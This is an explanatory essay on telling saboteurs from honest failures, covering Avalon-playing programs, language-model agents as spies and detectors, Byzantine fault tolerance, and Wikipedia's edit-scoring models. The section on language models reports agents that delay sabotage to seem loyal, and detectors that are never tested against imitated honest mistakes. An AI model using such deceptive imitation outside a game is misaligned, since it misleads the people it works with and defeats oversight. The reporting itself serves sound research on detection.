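Researchers often study imitation with hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The best studied is *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game for five to ten players. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) describe the five-player version in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*:

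1. The game secretly assigns three players to the Resistance and two to the Spies. The Spies know who everyone is working for, but most Resistance players know only their own side.
2. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission. Everyone votes openly, and if a majority rejects the team, the next player proposes one.
3. Each member of an approved team secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, while Spies may choose either. A single choice of failure makes the mission fail.
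4. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones.
5. Three successful missions win the game for the Resistance, and three failed ones win it for the Spies.

In *Avalon*, one Resistance player, Merlin, also knows who the Spies are. If the Resistance completes three missions, a Spy called the Assassin names the player he thinks is Merlin, and the Spies win if he is right. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without being too obvious. *The Resistance*, the simpler game on which *Avalon* is based, has no Merlin.

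### How DeepRole updates its beliefs

Serrino and colleagues built a program called DeepRole that plays the five-player game. It learned by playing against itself, and repeatedly made an action more likely if that action would have done better than what it had been doing. To infer the roles, it considers all 60 ways of assigning them: ten possible pairs of Spies, three possible Merlins for each pair, and two possible Assassins. Its belief in an assignment $\rho$ after a public history $h$ is

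$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b(\rho) \times \mathbf{1}[\rho \text{ is possible given } h] \times \prod_i \pi_i(h \mid \rho).$$

The first factor is the belief before the game, which is equal for all 60 assignments. The second is 0 if the history rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise. The last is the product of each player's probability of acting as the history requires in the role that $\rho$ gives them.

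Suppose players A and B go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a Spy, so the two Spies cannot be CD, CE or DE, and 42 of the 60 role assignments remain. DeepRole needs the second factor to rule out the other 18 because it calculates the players' probabilities separately. If A and B were both loyal, each would certainly have chosen success, so the product alone would not rule out those assignments, even though the mission could not then have failed.

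A successful mission doesn't rule out any player as a Spy, and how much it changes DeepRole's estimates depends on the Spy strategy used in the calculation. To an outside observer, player A has a 40% chance of being a Spy at the start. If each Spy sabotages half of their missions, a successful first mission by A and B lowers this chance to 28%. If Spies always let the first mission succeed, it stays at 40%.

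DeepRole played with humans on a website but couldn't read or write chat messages. When it joined four humans, it won 60% of 80 games, compared with 48% for a human in the same position. Serrino and colleagues also inspected its beliefs and found that it quickly identified the Spies in games that the Resistance won, but had often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed.

### How often the loyal side can win

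Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, calculated how often the Resistance wins if both sides play as well as possible.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, with one Spy hidden from him | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, with both Spies hidden from him | 27.8% | 29.1% |

If everyone knew who the Spies were, the Resistance would always win. In the five-player game without special roles, it has a 30% chance because the Spies can imitate loyal players. Carminati and colleagues prove that this chance is the same if both two-player missions succeed automatically, so the Spies lose nothing by cooperating on them. The Resistance then needs one more success from three missions of three players each. Only one of the ten possible trios contains no Spies. If the Spies otherwise behave like loyal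 players, the Resistance can only guess, and trying three different trios gives it a 30% chance of finding the right one.

These figures assume that the players can send private messages and that the Spies know the Resistance's strategy in advance and choose the best reply to it. The second assumption is essential because a saboteur can copy honest behavior only if it knows what that behavior looks like. If the loyal players could agree on a password that the Spies didn't know, they could all announce it at the start and expose the Spies.

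People playing in person rarely have private channels, and Carminati and colleagues suspect that they couldn't understand most of the optimal strategies anyway. When all five players were copies of DeepRole, which can't send messages, the Resistance won 34% of games that included Merlin, about half the rate that perfect play with private messages would guarantee. Much of an informed teammate's value seems to depend on whether it can safely share what it knows.

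### Language models as spies and detectives

Language models can learn to delay sabotage. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played 188 games of *Avalon*. The evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in nine of 12 five-player games with medium or high reasoning effort. They did this in none of the six matching games with low effort, although they did it in 27 of 76 other low-effort games. The samples are small, but the exact solution also allows the Spies to cooperate early without any disadvantage.

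Most of the agents also remembered earlier games. In a run of 50 games with the same five agents, the two with the best reputations after game 20 joined 46% more missions in the remaining games than the two with the worst. Roles were random in every game, so a good reputation did not guarantee loyalty. Some agents noticed this and warned the others against relying on pairs they had trusted before.

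The loyal side seems harder for language models to play, as it is for perfect players in games without Merlin. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B won 27% of games as a loyal player and 64% as an evil one, against opponents running on GPT-5.4.

Part of the difficulty is plain logic. Suppose two of five players are evil, a mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is good. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, found that smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to make this deduction. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, tested ways of identifying each player's exact role in records of human games. Given the public evidence, a language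 model alone was right at most 14% of the time, while guessing would have scored 27%. A program that only ruled out impossible assignments scored 28%, and adding what the players had said raised this to 34%.

Rahimirad and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. Their system, GRAIL, tracks beliefs with a probability model and uses a language model to interpret and write messages. In six-player games without Merlin, three GRAIL agents and one loyal human faced two novice human saboteurs. The loyal side won 67% of 15 games, compared with 27% of another 15 in which OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GRAIL. Perfect saboteurs would hold the loyal side to 33%, so these novices were probably far from perfect imitators. GRAIL was still much less certain about them than about language-model saboteurs, so they hid better than the models did.

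More recent models are better at identifying saboteurs. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 25 five-player games with dialogue written by language models. Claude Opus 5.5 named both evil players in 18 games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, while guessing would succeed in about four. A version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on similar games also named both in 18. On 20 games between humans, the trained Qwen model named the right pair in only seven.

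The mission results alone identified the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 artificial games, so most of the evidence came from the dialogue. But Saad and colleagues gave good and evil players mostly different ways of talking. Only good players could use the group of tactics that includes honest mistakes and sincere false beliefs, so the detectors were never tested on a saboteur instructed to imitate such mistakes or beliefs.

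### Missions that can fail honestly

When Saad and colleagues prepared the correct answers, they also treated a player as certainly evil if that player had been the detective's only partner on a failed mission. This rule is sound in *Avalon* because loyal players can't choose failure. In a real team, the rule could produce a false accusation, because the teammate might have had a broken sensor.

Suppose we change *Avalon* so that each loyal player on a mission accidentally causes it to fail 10% of the time, while Spies always make it fail. If a mission by A and B fails, an outside observer can no longer be certain that at least one of them is a Spy, but the probability is still 92%. It is this high mainly because two of the five players are Spies. In a large organization where one member in 100 is a saboteur, the probability that A or B is a saboteur after the same failure would be only about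 10%.

The Spies could also imitate the accidents by choosing failure just 10% of the time. Failed missions would then carry no information about who the Spies were, however many games they played. But without Merlin and the Assassin, the Spies would win only about 9% of games, exactly as often as a team with no Spies would lose through accidents alone.

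## Whether a team needs to know the intent

If a Spy makes missions fail only as often as loyal players do by accident, the Resistance loses nothing by mistaking him for a loyal player. Many engineers similarly build systems that survive a limited number of bad machines, whether those machines are broken or hostile.

### Surviving failures of any kind

A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly whatever some of its members do. A bad member may crash, send garbled data, or tell one colleague the truth and another a lie. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, though some may be traitors. They proved that the loyal generals can always agree on a plan if fewer than one third of the generals are traitors, and that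 no method guarantees it otherwise.

To see why the limit is one third, suppose the doors are so heavy that two partners, Ann and Ben, have to push together. The scout gives each of them its word separately, and each then tells the other what the scout said. Loyal partners should always go to the same door, and if the scout is loyal, it should be the door the scout named. One saboteur among the three can prevent this:

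1. Suppose the scout is loyal and says "left" to both. Ben is the saboteur and tells Ann that he heard "right". Ann should go left.
2. Now suppose the scout is the saboteur. It says "left" to Ann and "right" to Ben, and Ben truthfully tells Ann that he heard "right".
3. Ann hears the same words in both cases, so she goes left in both.
4. By the same reasoning, Ben goes right in the second case, because that is what the scout told him. The two loyal partners end up at different doors.

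A third partner, Cal, solves the problem. Each partner now compares three words, the one it heard and the two that the others report, and follows the majority. If the scout is loyal, at most one report is false, so the majority matches the scout's word. If the scout is the saboteur, all three partners are loyal and compare the same three words, so they agree. In general, surviving $f$ bad members takes a team of at least

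$$n = 3f + 1.$$

The argument doesn't depend on the scout's motives, because a scout whose radio garbles some messages could also send "left" to Ann and "right" to Ben. Digital signatures remove the one-third limit if messages arrive on time, because Ben can prove to Ann what the scout sent him.

Ignoring the cause requires more machines, though. If machines can only crash, standard designs for networks with unpredictable delays need $2f+1$ of them to survive $f$ failures. A team that knows its machines can only crash therefore needs 21 to survive ten failures, while a team that has to allow for false messages needs 31.

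The guarantee also ensures only that the partners agree on what the scout said, and the scout may be wrong about where the supplies are. If the scout tells everyone the same wrong room, they all go there and find it empty. Several scouts could outvote a bad one, but this would fail, as SecMAS would, if the same mistake misled most of them.

### Practicing with a teammate that fails

Learning agents can prepare for bad teammates during training. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, present a method called MARTA that makes agents malfunction on purpose:

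1. A program called the Switcher watches the team and decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one.
2. Another program, the Adversary, takes over that agent's actions. In one version it acts at random, and in the other it learns to do as much harm as possible.
3. The other agents go on trying to earn a high team return, and so learn to cope with the failure.

The Switcher tries to maximize

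$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + c \, m_t\big)\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $m_t$ is 1 if an agent malfunctions and 0 otherwise. It therefore gains when the team does badly but pays $c$ for each malfunction. In a traffic game, it learned to cause most of its malfunctions at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave. If $c$ is close to zero, the Switcher can cause malfunctions everywhere, and the agents become too cautious to perform well.

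Mguni and colleagues compared teams trained with and without MARTA in games where agents sometimes malfunctioned. MARTA raised the final return by 11% in the traffic game, 21% in a chasing game and 45% in a food-gathering game. In battles from the video game *StarCraft*, it raised the return by 115% for teams of three but only 9% for teams of eight, perhaps because a larger team can more easily spare a member. The results are averages of three training runs. A version of MARTA that caused malfunctions at random moments did much worse, so the timing of the malfunctions mattered.

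Although the harmful version of the Adversary is a saboteur by definition, Mguni and colleagues describe MARTA as a defense against malfunctions and treat teammates that deliberately mislead others as a separate problem. In their tests, malfunctions occurred with a fixed probability at each step, so the trained teams never faced an opponent that had studied their habits and timed its attacks accordingly.

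### When selfish members outnumber faulty ones

Designing for a limited number of bad members doesn't help if most members have a reason to misbehave. Suppose 100 people agree to store backup copies of one another's files. Each would save disk space by quietly deleting the others' files. If 95 do so, that is far more than the 33 bad members a Byzantine fault-tolerant system of this size can survive.

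Aiyer and colleagues designed the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) model for services like this. "Rational" here means selfish. Altruistic members follow the rules even when doing so is against their own interests. The designers choose rules under which rational members benefit most by cooperating. If 95 members are rational or altruistic and five are Byzantine, only those five count toward the limit.

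The BAR model puts selfish members in their own class because they respond to incentives, but it groups saboteurs with faulty components such as broken disks.

### The cost of the wrong remedy

A team that wants to restore its score as well as survive may need to know more. Suppose 100 episodes of the door game remain, each worth 1 point. The team can spend 10 points on a new sensor, 20 on training that makes a weak scout right 90% of the time, 2 on explaining the code, or 40 on hiring a new scout that is always right. The table shows the total points the team loses, including those spent on the remedy.

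| Decision | Randomly faulty sensor | Misread clues | Partner's-side code | Saboteur that always lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor | 10 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| Training | 70 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Explaining the code | 52 | 42 | 2 | 102 |
| New scout at 40 points | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New scout at 1 point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a new scout costs 40 points, each cause calls for a different decision. If it costs 1 point, the team should replace the scout in every case and doesn't need to know what went wrong. A company with a room full of cheap, identical servers is in roughly this position.

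The team can often decide what to do without being certain of the cause. Suppose it knows that the scout is either a saboteur, with probability $p$, or is using the partner's-side code. Explaining the code loses $2 + 100p$ points on average, which is less than the 40 points lost by hiring a new scout as long as $p$ is below 38%. If the remaining episodes were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the team should hire a new scout once $p$ reached 3.8%.

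The team could also explain the code and watch what happens, which limits the loss if a saboteur keeps lying. But a saboteur can adapt by telling the truth until an important episode. Training can also make things worse. A saboteur that reads clues correctly 60% of the time and always names the other door is right 40% of the time. If training raises its accuracy at reading clues to 90%, it will be right only 10% of the time.

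These losses don't include the harm to a loyal scout that is removed from the team. That harm may not matter for a robot, but the scouts on Wikipedia are people.

### Two questions about every edit

English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, which appear immediately, without review. Volunteers called patrollers look for bad edits and revert them, restoring the earlier text. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe a service that helped patrollers by scoring edits automatically. When its developers asked patrollers what they wanted it to find, they learned that patrollers responded very differently to plain vandalism than to damaging edits that looked like the mistakes of somebody trying to help. Patrollers felt that people who made such mistakes needed a constructive reply.

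ORES therefore had one model for whether an edit was damaging and another for whether its author had acted in good faith. A patroller reverts a damaging edit whatever the author's intent, but the intent affects whether the author then gets advice, a warning or a ban.

Volunteers supplied the training labels through an online form that hid who had made each edit. In a test on 19,445 English edits, the damage model caught 412 of the 743 damaging ones and wrongly flagged 713 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged edits were harmless. At a more sensitive setting, the model caught 75% of damaging edits while reducing the number that patrollers had to check by 88%. These errors are tolerable when a person reviews each flagged edit, but would be much more serious if a program banned the editors who made them.

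The good-faith labels are harder to check, because nobody asked the people who made the edits what they had intended. In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 12 Wikipedia editors labeled edits together and discussed their disagreements. They decided that an edit was in good faith if it was "reasonably plausible" that the person who made it wanted to improve the article, and that they should assume good faith unless they had a concrete reason not to. By this standard, a vandal's edit that changes a date to another believable date will often be labeled as good faith.

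Kuo and colleagues also compared the group's labels with those that single volunteers had given 90 of the same edits for ORES. The labels differed on damage for 27 edits and on intent for 18. When other editors reassessed the disputed edits, they tended to agree with the group, so some of the labels that ORES learned from were probably wrong.

Of the 757 edits the group labeled, 61% were damaging and 48% were in bad faith, so at least 13% were damaging but well meant. That is about one in five of the damaging edits. The share across Wikipedia may be different, because the editors mostly chose edits they came across while patrolling.

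Several edits by the same person are better evidence of intent than one. Techdirt's *Using AI To Detect Problematic Edits On Wikipedia* quotes Halfaker as saying that someone with a run of bad scores is probably a vandal, while someone with mostly good scores and a couple of bad ones probably means well. But a newcomer whose first edit is a mistake has no good scores to suggest that they mean well.

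### Newcomers who meant well

Wikipedia grew very quickly between 2005 and 2007, and its patrollers came to rely on prediction models and standard warning messages. Halfaker and Geiger summarize earlier research which found that this made newcomers' first experience impersonal and dismissive, and caused a steady decline in the number of editors. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, cite evidence that people make better contributions after their edits are reverted, but that sanctioned newcomers are less likely to stay, especially if nobody explains what they did wrong.

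Nobody knows exactly how many reverts are mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor restored a reverted edit. Among edits with scores near the thresholds at which ORES flags them, this happened to 3–4% of reverts. The true error rate could be much higher, because a third editor may never see a newcomer's reverted edit.

They also compared edits just above and just below these levels, which should be almost equally good. Patrollers reverted flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for established editors. Third parties were less likely to undo the reverts of flagged edits, so the flags seem to have drawn attention to damage by people whom patrollers had trusted too easily. However, the model was also biased against outsiders. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, it gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if the author had an account and an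 8.8% chance if not.

Blocking a whole group can prevent more help than harm. Wikipedia blocks edits made through Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, because Tor has a reputation for vandalism. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) found 11,363 edits that got past the block.

| Author | Edits reverted | Edits judged damaging by the researchers |
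|---|---|---|
| Tor user | 41% | 30% |
| Other user without an account | 30% | 28% |
| Account holder making a first edit | 35% | 35% |

The reverts in the table date from 2007 to 2013, while the researchers judged a sample that runs to 2018. If the two sets of edits are comparable, at least a quarter of the reverted Tor edits did no damage. For first edits, the share reverted matches the share judged damaging, but patrollers could still have reverted some good edits and missed as many bad ones.

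Tor users did take part in more edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo one another's changes. Tran and colleagues also note that technically skilled saboteurs can return after a ban under new identities. A ban may therefore stop an honest beginner more effectively than a determined vandal.

### One score instead of two

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, has since moved the ORES models to a newer system called Lift Wing and stopped improving the damage and good-faith models. The foundation's *ORES* recommends replacing both with Revert Risk, which gives a single score for how likely an edit is to be reverted. One reason was that the damage and good-faith scores were very strongly inversely correlated, so the good-faith score seemed to add little.

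But a strong correlation between damage and bad faith across all edits can hide how many damaging edits are honest mistakes. Suppose 960 of 1,000 edits are harmless and well meant, 28 are vandalism and 12 are honest mistakes that do damage. Damage and bad faith then have a correlation of 0.83, and a patroller who assumes that every damaging edit is vandalism judges the intent behind 988 edits correctly. The patroller would mistake the other 12 for vandalism, and those are 30% of the damaging edits.

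In September 2023, Halfaker objected on a developers' mailing list that the change would lose the distinction between intentional and unintentional damage. Wikimedia's engineers replied that many of the old models relied on data that was years out of date, and that a small team could not maintain hundreds of separate models. One of them, who signed as Chris, added that years of work on the old models had covered only about 33 of 330 wikis.

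Which model is better depends on what it is supposed to predict. The foundation reports that Revert Risk predicts reverts better than ORES in almost all cases. Kuo and colleagues, who include Halfaker, tested both models on the damage labels from their group of editors. ORES scored a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 84% of the time, and Revert Risk did so 79% of the time. In one case, Revert Risk correctly predicted that an edit would be reverted, but the edit had removed vandalism and it was the vandal who reverted it.

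A model that learns from reverts can also learn patrollers' mistakes. If patrollers have been too quick to reject newcomers, the model can learn to do the same. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) tried to limit such problems in a multilingual version of Revert Risk, described in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. They removed many edit-war reverts from the data and trained one model only on edits by people without accounts, to reduce bias against them.

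A February 2026 fault report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public list of technical tasks, suggests that patrollers were still using filters based on the older ORES models. The foundation plans to give Revert Risk filters to wikis that never had those models. Patrollers there will get help finding edits to revert, but will have to judge for themselves whether the author needs a warning or advice.
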